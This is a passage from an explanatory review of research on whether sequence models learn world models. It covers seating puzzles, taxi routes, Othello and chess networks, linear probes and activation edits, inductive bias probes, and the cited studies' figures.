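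For general language models, the researchers used a puzzle in which three people, A, B and C, sit in three seats. The state is the set of seatings that fit all the statements so far. "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1, C is in seat 3" lead to the same state, because both leave A, B, C as the only possible seating. The researchers gave a model one set of statements, let it reason in writing, and asked whether a further statement was possible. To test compression, they tried up to five further statements, and the model failed if it gave different answers after the two equivalent sets.

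| Model | Solves complete puzzles | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

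The paper is inconsistent about the highest compression score. Its main text says that no model exceeds 40%, and its appendix puts the maximum at 0.35, but its table gives Qwen 1.5 (110B) a score of 0.53. The next-highest score is 0.35, so the researchers may have written the text before adding that model. Either way, GPT-4 solved every complete puzzle but failed the compression test in about four cases out of five.

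A model can score low on this test even if it judges most statements correctly. Suppose that a model judges 84% of statements correctly and that its errors are independent. It gives the same answer after both sets of statements with probability $0.84^2+0.16^2\approx 0.73$, and it does so for all five statements with probability $0.73^5\approx 0.21$, which is GPT-4's score. The metric does not distinguish scattered mistakes of this kind from a systematic failure to recognise equivalent states.

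All eight models date from 2022 to 2024, and nobody appears to have published these two metrics for the reasoning models that followed. The nearest later evidence is *RiddleBench* (2025), which instead measures how often models solve reasoning puzzles, including larger seating arrangements. All the models tested struggled with the seating puzzles. A common error was to place the first few people correctly and then break an early condition when placing a later one. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, solved 69.26% of the whole benchmark, though stronger models have appeared since.

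*Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) asks a language model to write out the chess position after a list of moves. It then compares the sequences of $m$ moves that are legal from that position with those that are legal from the true one. A misplaced pawn that hardly affects play therefore counts as a smaller error than a misplaced queen. The comparison takes more computation as $m$ grows, which limits how far ahead a tester can look.

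### Why random training data help

In both the taxi and the Othello experiments, networks trained on random moves recovered the rules much better than networks trained on purposeful ones. One likely reason is that random moves include legal moves that good drivers and players avoid. But the networks trained on random moves also had more training data, more than a hundred times as much in Othello.

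In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) compared three kinds of training data in equal amounts. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter language model from Google released in 2024, to write plans for two puzzles. Blocksworld involves stacking blocks in a given order, one at a time, and a simplified Logistics puzzle involves delivering packages by plane. The training plans were optimal solutions, plain random walks of two to five steps, or random walks that never returned to an earlier state. With each kind of data, the model solved at least 97% of new problems of the same size as those in training.

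Emami and colleagues then stopped each plan at a random step and checked whether the model gave every legal next action a higher probability than every illegal one. It did so in about 81% of plans after training on plain random walks, 29% after walks without returns, and 9% after optimal plans. Walks without returns leave out legal actions that undo earlier ones, and the researchers suggest that this explains the drop from 81% to 29%.

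The advantage disappeared on larger problems. When tested with six blocks, after training on three to five, the model trained on plain random walks reached none of its goals. The model trained on walks without returns reached 53%, and the one trained on optimal plans reached 59%, though that last figure varied widely between training runs. Plain random walks often double back, so they seldom get far from where they started. Random data seem to help with the rules only in the parts of the domain they cover.

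Chess is a partial exception. Balogh and Jelasity tested chess networks against an opponent that moved at random. The network trained on ten million random games failed in 67.3% of games, while the one trained on 16 million human games failed in 10.7%, or 49.5% when each game began with 60 random moves. Training on random data therefore does not guarantee a more reliable network. The comparison does not settle which network knows the rules better, because the human-game network had more training games, and Balogh and Jelasity think that such networks tend to steer play back towards familiar positions.

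### How much depends on the threshold

Balogh and Jelasity object that the threshold $\epsilon$ is ad hoc. A turn with a probability of 1.1% counts as accepted and one with 0.9% as rejected, so a tiny difference between two histories can produce a compression error. Vafa and colleagues repeated the taxi tests with other thresholds, on smaller samples:

| Threshold $\epsilon$ | Shortest paths: compression | Shortest paths: recall | Random walks: compression | Random walks: recall |
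|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Lowering the threshold improves compression simply because the network accepts more continuations, until it behaves like the model on the line that allows both moves everywhere. At the lowest threshold, the random-walk network has almost perfect compression but distinguishes almost none of the sequences that lead to different states.

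The shortest-path network does poorly at every threshold, but the random-walk network's results depend much more on the choice. At 0.0001, the random-walk network scores 0.79 on compression and nearly perfectly on distinction, which is much better than failing on half of the states. Vafa and colleagues also tried accepting a fixed number of top-ranked turns, or the top-ranked turns that together make up a given share of the probability. The random-walk network again did best, but its scores were not perfect.

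Balogh and Jelasity's attack needs no cut-off, because it uses the network's probabilities only to choose its own moves and counts as a success only if the network then chooses an illegal move. It cannot detect legal moves that the network never makes. The ranking used by Emami and colleagues needs no cut-off either, but it covers only one action ahead. Laufer and Kleinberg's 2025 workshop paper, *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, proposes a graded version of the two tests. The graded version checks whether a model's probabilities differ by no more than a set amount after histories that reach the same state, and by at least another set amount after histories that reach different states. A small variation around 1% then no longer counts as a complete failure, though the tester still has to choose the two amounts.

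### Rules that no finite automaton can describe

Although the two tests are defined for finite automata, they also work for some rules that no finite automaton can describe. Take sequences of brackets in which each closing bracket must match an earlier opening one. The state is the number of open brackets, which has no upper limit, so no finite automaton can describe the rule. The sequences "(" and "(()" each leave one bracket open, so they should have the same continuations. The continuation "))" is legal when two brackets are open but not when only one is, so it distinguishes those two states. Vafa and colleagues expect their ideas to extend to richer domains but leave that work to others. Balogh and Jelasity define their own test for any rules that determine which continuations are legal.

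Both tests need a way to check whether a continuation is legal and a way to find two histories that lead to the same state. In medicine, nobody can say exactly when two patients' histories are equivalent.

### Usual routes and possible routes

A network that learns from shortest paths is trained to predict the turns taxis usually take, which are only some of the legal ones. Its training data contains no routes that circle a block for no reason, so a good predictor should give such turns almost no probability, although they are legal. This lowers distinction recall, because the true boundary contains many pointless routes that a good predictor would reject. It also lowers distinction precision, because the network may accept a turn east in one state and reject it in another only because east leads towards the destination in the first.

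The objection is weaker for compression. Two histories reach the same state only if both the current intersection and the destination match, and the shortest route between them does not depend on how the car arrived. A network that had learned shortest routes perfectly would therefore continue the same way after both histories, so the tested network's score of 0.10 needs another explanation.

The choice of histories may partly explain the result. The researchers generated them as random walks and kept only those in which the network gave every turn a probability above the threshold. Many of these histories may still be unlike any shortest route, and the training data do not determine what should follow them. Another explanation applies to the noisy-path network. The turns a car has already taken are evidence about the simulated traffic, so an ideal predictor of those data would sometimes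 predict different continuations after two histories that lead to the same state.

The detour results are harder to explain away. In this test, a route fails only if it uses a street that does not exist or ends in the wrong place, so unusual routes are not penalized. After a single detour, the shortest-path network usually could not produce a legal route. It had never seen a detour in training, but someone who had learned the streets from those same routes would not need to have seen one to find another way to the destination.

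A tester can reduce the problem by training on random data, or by retraining the network on a new task that depends only on the state, as Vafa and colleagues did in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. The network's activations may also contain information that is missing from its output. Emami and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use the activations of each of their models to separate legal from illegal actions almost perfectly. This was true even of models trained on optimal plans, whose own probabilities ranked the actions correctly in only 9% of cases.

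## Looking for the state inside the network

Researchers train a *probe* to look for information that a network holds but that may not appear in its output. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one fact about the state from the network's activations, such as what is on a particular square of a board.

Othello-GPT is the best-known case. Memorizing games could not explain its nearly perfect score on the legal-move test, so Li, Hopkins and colleagues used probes to check whether the network was computing the state of the board.

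### How to train and score a probe

Othello-GPT has eight layers. For each move in a game it holds a list of 512 numbers, which every layer updates before passing it on. The researchers trained separate probes for each layer, in four steps:

1. Run games through the trained network without changing it, and save the 512 numbers that one layer produces after each move.
2. Use a short program to work out the real board after the same moves, and label every square black, white or empty.
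3. Train the probe to predict a square's label from the 512 numbers, using 80% of the examples.
4. Count the probe's errors on the other 20%.

A *linear* probe scores each label with a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, then turns the scores into probabilities. Its output is $\text{softmax}(Wx)$, where $x$ is the list of numbers and $W$ is the table of weights. A *nonlinear* probe computes some intermediate numbers first, so it can detect combinations that no weighted sum can.

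An error rate means little on its own. Only 47% of the squares in these data are occupied, so a probe that always answers "empty" is already right 53% of the time. The list of moves is also the network's input, and even a network with random weights passes on some trace of it. The researchers therefore trained the same probes on an untrained copy of the network. Whatever a probe achieves there comes from the input and from the probe's own learning, and only the improvement beyond that can come from the network's training. These are the error rates at the seventh layer:

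| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.7% | 26.2% |
| Championship games | 23.8% | 11.4% |
| Random games | 22.2% | 1.7% |

Knowing only which squares are occupied would roughly account for the untrained network's results. A square is occupied if its token has appeared in the transcript, which even a linear probe can detect. A probe that identified every occupied square but guessed the colours would be wrong on half of the 47% of squares that are occupied, an error rate of about 23.5%. The probes on the untrained network do slightly worse than that. The nonlinear probe hardly improves on the linear one there, so it isn't working out the colours by itself. Its 1.7% error rate on the network trained on random games must therefore depend on something that network learned.

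A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. The network never receives the probe's output, so the probe has no effect on its predictions. A probe can also gain accuracy from regularities that have little to do with the network. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) got 61.8% of squares right just by naming the most common label for each square at each point in a game.

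### Editing one square of the internal board

To find out whether Othello-GPT used the board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the activations and watched what happened to the predicted moves. They took a partial game with board $B$ and chose a square, for example one with a white disc. They let $B'$ be the same board with that disc turned black. They left the list of moves alone and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output matched $B'$:

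$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x),B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's output, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The network then predicted the next move from the edited activations.

The edit worked best when the researchers repeated it in every layer from the fourth onwards. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour. Later layers can still draw on unedited information from earlier moves, so a single edit may not last.

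If $N$ moves are legal on $B'$, the network's top $N$ predictions should be exactly those moves. The researchers counted each missing legal move and each illegal move in the top $N$ as an error. In 1,000 ordinary positions, the average number of errors was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. These positions are a harder test because the training data contain no examples of what may follow them.

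The researchers used the same method to find which squares a prediction depends on, changing each square in turn and recording how much the probability of the network's preferred move fell. For the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that make the move legal. For the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as expected of a network that has learned to predict good moves. The random-game network is also the one that scored nearly perfectly on compression and distinction.

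### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

A linear probe did little better on the trained network than on the untrained one, which suggested that Othello-GPT stored the board in a complicated form. This matters if information counts as a world model only when a simple function can extract it, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose.

Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes had done poorly because of how the discs were labelled. They relabelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe got 99.6% of squares right, compared with at most 75.0% with the labels "black" and "white". Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, used the same labels on their own version of the network and reached 99.5%.

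Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn. Whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player moving and which belong to the opponent, so labeling the discs that way lets one set of rules cover both players.

A linear probe cannot recover a disc's colour from this code because it computes a weighted sum, using the same weights on every turn. "Mine" means black when Black is to move and white when White is to move, so no fixed weight works for both. The nonlinear probe could combine a disc's owner with whose turn it was, which explains why it succeeded with the original labels.

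The untrained control in this experiment looks unreliable. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on an untrained network got 34% to 37% of squares right, which is worse than always answering "empty". They also report 61.8% for naming the most common label, which is a better baseline. The probe on the trained network is still far above that, at 99.6%.

The linear code also makes the intervention much simpler. Nanda and colleagues just add a vector at each layer:

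$$x' = x + \alpha\,p_d$$

The vector $p_d$ is the probe's direction for the label $d$ ("mine", "yours" or "empty") on the chosen square, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the edit. Adding the "mine" direction to turn an opponent's disc produced 0.10 errors on average, against 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 with no edit. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02 errors.

Part of the calculation is easy to trace. In the first layer, attention heads, the parts of a network that copy information between positions in the sequence, spread the record of which squares have been played. The direction for "empty" is nearly opposite to the one for "played", and a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy right after this step. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the relative code. The activations also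 record which discs the latest move flipped.

But the network's internal board doesn't explain every prediction. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Few squares are empty by then and each is more likely to be legal, so cruder cues may be enough. Yet editing the internal board in 1,000 endgame positions still changed the predictions correctly, with 0.112 errors on average. The network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

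### A board that is present but unused

Hazineh and colleagues trained Othello networks of several sizes, from one layer to eight. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves 94.9% of the time. Linear probes reading the board from the first layer of the eight-layer network got 90.8% of squares right, and they did about as well on one-layer networks.

To test whether a network used its internal board, the researchers took two possible next moves that led from the same position to different boards. They edited the activations for the second board until the probe's output matched the first board. If the network relied on its internal board, its predictions should then have resembled those it made for the first board. The edit had no such effect in one-layer networks, but it worked about as well in a four-layer network as in an eight-layer one.

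The eight-layer network also had layers where the board was present but unused. Edits in the middle layers changed its predictions, but edits in the last two had no effect, even though the probes were close to their most accurate there. The structure of the network may explain part of this. After the final layer, the network does little more than take a weighted sum of the activations to score each move, and no weighted sum over the squares can check whether a line of discs is trapped. The same is true after the only layer of a one-layer network, so in either network, a board that first becomes readable in the final layer comes too late to help with the choice of move.

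These results are averages over only 50 games, and each edit changed a single layer. A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because later layers in a deep network may have restored the original board.

### Other networks and other methods

All this work used small networks built like GPT-2. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven kinds of model on Othello: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Training on ordinary text first often raised the error rate. On championship games, GPT-2 predicted illegal moves 13.6% of the time with this earlier training and 5.6% without it.

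The models trained on all the random games had error rates between 2.8% and 6.2% when they had to produce two moves at a time. The size of this jump is puzzling, because if each move has less than a 0.1% chance of being illegal, two in a row should fail less than 0.2% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard connect the result with long-term planning, but producing a legal second move only requires updating the board after the first.

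They also wanted evidence that did not depend on probes, because probes can pick up accidental correlations and don't show how the information fits together. They took the activations of two networks for the same partial games and searched for one linear transformation that maps the first set onto the second. The match reached 99% in the best cases, even when the procedure had no information about which activations belonged to the same position.

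Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the probes. It suggests that different architectures develop similar activations. But the two researchers compared the networks' final layers, which lead almost directly to the choice of move. Two networks that predict the same legal moves should have similar activations there whether or not they compute a board.

Another way to avoid choosing labels in advance is to train a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a set of features, with only a few active at once. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders with linear probes on Othello-GPT. The autoencoder's features included the colour of discs and their stability, a strategic property that earlier researchers had not looked for. Stability is not part of the rules, so the network may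 represent more than the state it needs for legal moves.

### A board built from local rules

Probes and edits do not explain how the network computes the board state. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report on the forum LessWrong, four researchers studied individual neurons and attention heads to find out.

One rule they found in the first two layers is roughly that if A4 has been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule is wrong if B4 or C4 is actually "mine", and later layers then have to correct the error. Across many positions, the internal board wavered in this way from layer to layer, as expected if the network were adding up rules that are usually but not always right.

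The network seems to find legal moves by a similar method. There are 1,036 patterns of discs on the board that make a move legal. The researchers found 610 neurons that each responded almost perfectly to a small group of patterns that make the same move legal. Neurons in three layers covered 75.2% of the patterns at this level of accuracy, and 90.6% by a looser standard. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which is useful because some moves, such as corners, are almost never legal early in a game.

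Switching off a pattern neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, which suggests that each of these neurons contributes little. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons suppress moves. The researchers' best guess is that the network uses a bag of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it had also learned one compact algorithm.

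General language models use a similar method for arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J solve problems such as "226 – 68 =". They replaced the activation of one component at a time with its value from a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to account for most of the model's performance.

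One of these neurons responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even. Each adds a little to the scores of certain answers, and the model gives the correct one, 158, because its total score is highest. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%.

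Nikankin and colleagues also tried to explain the model's mistakes. On average, the sums it got wrong had more matching neurons than the sums it got right, but these neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer. One weakness of the study is that people defined the rules, and a neuron counted as following a rule if its activity overlapped enough with the rule's predictions. The models also read numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, which makes the digit-by-digit methods that children learn hard to use.

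### Whether local rules contradict a world model

For Othello-GPT, the local rules mostly describe how the network builds its world model. The evidence from editing still holds, because changing the network's representation of the board changes the predicted moves to match, however that representation is produced. This is true even for boards that cannot occur in a real game.

The architecture also leaves few alternatives. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, too few to update the board one move at a time over a game of up to 60 moves. It also cannot start from the finished board of the previous move, because the next board has to be complete by the same layer. Readers raised both points in comments on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. One of them added that an ordinary program for checking moves also performs a long series of local checks. If a computer ran those checks all at once,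 they would look like many unrelated rules, even though a short program had generated them.

A rule that depends on whether a particular disc was just played can apply after one sequence of moves but not after another that reaches the same board. If later layers fail to correct the difference, the network treats the same state in two ways, which makes its world model less coherent. Such a model would probably be reliable in common positions and fail in rare ones. The researchers suggested checking whether Othello-GPT's few illegal moves occur in rare positions that its rules handle badly, but left this for later work.

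The arithmetic results are harder to reconcile with a full grasp of the rules. Many of the neurons support particular answers directly, without first producing a board-like representation that the rest of the network can use. Nikankin and colleagues argue that heuristics may be enough to find legal moves in a board game, but that no heuristic is likely to work for every possible sum. However, their models had to give each answer immediately. A reasoning model can write out the steps, so its accuracy may depend much less on these heuristics.

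### Chess learned from human games

Random games are convenient training data but unlike anything people produce. Earlier attempts to edit the internal board of an Othello network trained on human games had worked poorly. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there were too few of those games. He trained two networks on about 120 times as many human games, 16 million games of chess, which the networks read one character at a time. The larger network, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. All 100 of its sampled games had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

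A linear probe assigned each square of the chessboard one of 13 labels (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour). It was right 99.6% of the time on the trained network and 74.7% on an untrained one. Accuracy on the untrained network is so high partly because at least half the squares are always empty.

Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the vector for that piece and square from the activations. The network's next moves should then be legal on a board without the piece. Across 5,000 positions, 92.0% of its moves were legal on that board, compared with 40.5% when he left the activations alone. The method was imprecise, since deleting one pawn also made the positions of other pawns less distinct. Even so, the result shows that a network can learn to represent the board from enough human games, and that it uses this representation to choose moves.

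The network had also learned to estimate the players' skill. A probe could separate games by strong players from games by weak ones with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on the untrained network. Karvonen then added a "high skill" vector while the network played against a chess program. This raised its win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3% in games from the normal starting position, but from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. One possible explanation is that random moves resemble a weak player's, so the network continues the game as a weak player would. If so, an illegal or poor move from a network trained on human games may reflect its estimate of the players' skill as well as gaps in its knowledge of chess.

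### Places and dates in Llama 2

Unlike chess networks, which learn only from games, general language models learn from text on many subjects. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of almost 40,000 places. They trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token of its name. They also trained probes to predict dates, such as the years historical figures died.

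For the largest model, the probe's predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world and 86% for places in the United States, but only 36% for places in New York City, many of which are obscure. They accounted for about 84% of the variation in the dates of historical figures. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised the objection that the model might store only which country a place is in, and the probe could learn each country's location from its training examples. The probe's output would then look like a map even though the model contained none.

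To test this, they left all the places in one country out of the probe's training data and then tested the probe on them. The error for each place is the share of other places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own predicted location is, so 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. With some places from the same country in the training data, the largest model scored 0.071. With the whole country left out, it scored 0.164, still far better than chance. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others, but not in the right spot. When they left out a whole borough of New York, the error was 0.433, not much better than guessing.

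The researchers call this weak evidence that the model represents locations themselves, because it could also store a hierarchy of regions that cross national borders. They also warn that a probe's accuracy does not prove that the model uses the information. To strengthen the case, they looked for individual neurons that track place or time. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg raised the further possibility that counts of neighbouring words already contain a rough map.

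Even a perfect map of this kind would be static. A probe that finds Paris in the right place doesn't show that the model can track a traveller who sets off from there. Gurnee and Tegmark say they have found basic ingredients of a world model, which is a fair description.

### Improbable and impossible events

The more recent *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2026, looks for something closer to rules. It tests whether language models distinguish events that could happen from events that could not. Its main sentences come from *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) and fall into four groups: probable (cooling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday).

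Sentence probabilities are a poor guide to these differences. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues found conditions under which Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo all did worse than chance. The models assigned a higher probability to a car receiving a parking ticket from a brake than to some events that were unlikely but possible. The association between "brake" and "car" can affect the probability of the next word more than whether the event is possible.

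Lepori and colleagues looked at the activations instead. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as an improbable event and an impossible one, and recorded the activations at the final full stop. They subtracted one list of numbers from the other and averaged the differences over all the pairs, which gave a single vector $\bar v$. To classify a new pair with activations $r_+$ and $r_-$, they checked whether

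$$r_+\cdot\bar v > r_-\cdot\bar v.$$

The method is simpler than a trained probe, and it is less likely that the classifier, rather than the network, computes the answer. The researchers compared it with sentence probability, with random directions and with the directions along which the activations vary most.

They applied it to versions of GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 with up to 13 billion parameters. In models with at least two billion, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability at distinguishing every pair of categories, including on sentences designed to mislead. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) reports an accuracy of roughly 85% even for the hardest distinction, between improbable and impossible. The test is to match two sentences to their two categories, so guessing would score 50%.

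The researchers built the vectors from physical impossibilities and then tested them on other sets of sentences. Only one of those sets contained impossible events, some of them biological, such as a person about to be born with wings. So the evidence that the distinction carries over to new kinds of impossibility comes from a single dataset.

The vectors also matched people's uncertainty. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to predict how many people would call an event possible, either from the vectors or from the probability of the sentence. These are some of their examples with Gemma 2:

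| "Someone is about to..." | People who said "possible" | Estimate from the vectors | Estimate from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

It is less clear whether the models use this information. In a preliminary test, Lepori and colleagues added the vectors to the activations of two small models while they completed 30 sentence openings. For an opening about feeding a child, Gemma 2 suggested a spoon or a bottle of milk when no vector was added. With the "impossible" vector, its suggestions included a video game and a snake. On average, completions were less probable with the "impossible" vector than with the "improbable" one, and least probable with the "inconceivable" one.

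That is the expected order, but almost any large disturbance to a network makes its text stranger. The comparison was with no edit, rather than with a random vector of the same size. Everyday events also lack the exact check available in Othello, where the rules determine which moves should become legal after an edit. Lepori and colleagues suggest a more controlled test, in which researchers write sentences that break particular laws of physics and check whether each one can be identified as impossible from the activations.

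## Retraining the model on a small new task to see what it has learned

A probe can find the state in a network's activations but cannot show whether the network would use the state on a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues designed a test for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They give a trained network a small new task whose answers depend only on the state, then look at how it answers cases it has no examples of.

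They take the idea from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler found laws that predict where the planets will appear, and decades later Isaac Newton found the law of gravitation that explains them. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Keyon Vafa points out that both men's models predicted orbits well, and that Newton's ideas also carried over to new tasks. Newton's ideas apply to cannonballs and tides, for example. A tester who asks only about orbits therefore cannot tell whether a network's model is more like Kepler's or Newton's.

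### How the inductive bias probe works

A hundred labelled examples don't determine the label of the next one, because many functions fit them equally well. A learner's *inductive bias* is the kind of function it tends to choose among those that fit. Suppose someone marks a few of the car park's logs red or blue, always giving the same colour to logs that leave the same number of cars inside. One learner may colour new logs by the number of cars left inside, and another by the length of the log. Both can match all the examples, so only their answers on new logs show which rule each one uses.

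For games and other domains with separate states, the *inductive bias probe* works as follows:

1. Draw 100 sequences at random and work out which state each one reaches.
2. Toss a coin for each state and label the sequences 0 or 1 accordingly, so that sequences reaching the same state always share a label.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on these 100 examples.
4. Record the copy's answers on a separate set of sequences.
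5. Repeat with new labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.

The labels have no meaning, so the network can't have learned the answers in its earlier training. It has to label new sequences based on whatever similarities to the labeled ones it has learned to detect. Despite its name, this test differs from the probes of the previous section, which leave the network unchanged.

### Respecting and distinguishing the state

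Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that sequence $x$ reaches, and let $m(x;D)$ be the answer of the copy that learned from dataset $D$. The first score measures how far the network *respects* the state. It is the share of cases in which two sequences with the same state get the same answer, averaged over the datasets:

$$R=\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\Pr\big(m(x_i;D)=m(x_j;D)\;\big|\;\phi(x_i)=\phi(x_j)\big)\Big]$$

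The second measures how far it *distinguishes* states:

$$D^{*}=1-\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\Pr\big(m(x_i;D)=m(x_j;D)\;\big|\;\phi(x_i)\neq\phi(x_j)\big)\Big]$$

These are the counterparts of compression and distinction, applied to what a network learns next instead of to the continuations it allows.

Suppose a counter starts at the left end of a line, at position 1, and each token moves it left, moves it right or leaves it where it is. A tester fine-tunes four copies of a network on four sets of labels, and the copies answer as follows on three new sequences:

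| Sequence | Position reached | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| right, stay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| right, right | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two sequences reach the same position and get the same answer in three of the four sets, so $R=0.75$. Comparing the third sequence with each of the other two gives eight comparisons, and the answers agree in five, so $D^{*}=1-5/8=0.375$.

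With coin-toss labels, two unrelated answers agree half the time. Random answers therefore give $R=0.5$, and a learner can expect at most 0.5 on the second score. Vafa, Chang and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In the example, the rescaled scores are $2R-1=0.5$ and $2D^{*}=0.75$.

As with compression and distinction, neither score means much without the other. A network that always outputs 0 gets a perfect first score and a second score of 0, and one that outputs a random answer for each sequence gets the reverse.

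### Results on the line and in Othello

Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested two recurrent networks (an RNN and an LSTM), two newer state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2) and a transformer, the architecture behind GPT-2 and most current language models. The first four carry a fixed-size memory from one token to the next, whereas a transformer can access every earlier token. After next-token training, each model's top prediction was always legal on the line and was legal at least 99.2% of the time in Othello.

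The researchers also ran the probe on untrained networks with the same architectures, which learned the small tasks from scratch. These are the rescaled scores, with five positions on the line:

| Network | Next-token training | Line: respects | Line: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | No | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| RNN | Yes | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
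| LSTM | No | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM | Yes | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | No | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | Yes | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | No | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Mamba | Yes | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | No | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2 | Yes | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Next-token training helped all five networks respect the state on the line, though none came close to a perfect score. Scores were high with two or three positions and fell as the line grew longer, and the transformer did worst throughout.

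In Othello, training on 20 million games did not raise either of the transformer's scores. Its score for respecting state hardly changed, and its score for distinguishing states fell from 0.84 to 0.62. The other four networks scored higher on respecting state after training but lower on distinguishing states. Part of the fall in the distinguishing scores is not a real loss, because an untrained network that answers almost at random scores very high on that measure. The untrained RNN, which scored 0.23 for respecting state and 0.99 for distinguishing states, seems to be such a case.

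The paper says that all the networks did worse in Othello than on the line, but its table supports this only for the second score. On the first, every trained network except the LSTM scored higher in Othello.

The Othello test also covers only a small part of the game, the first ten moves. In a random sample of games, two sequences that reach the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could pass just by comparing lists of moves. To prevent this, the researchers used 210 ten-move openings that all lead to the same board.

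The second score also penalises a reasonable way of using the board. Coin-toss labels are independent, even for two boards that differ in a single disc. But a learner that looked only at the board would probably give similar boards similar answers, as most learners do, and this would lower its score. Comparing the network with a learner that receives the true board would show how much this matters. Vafa, Chang and colleagues make such a comparison for orbits but not for Othello.

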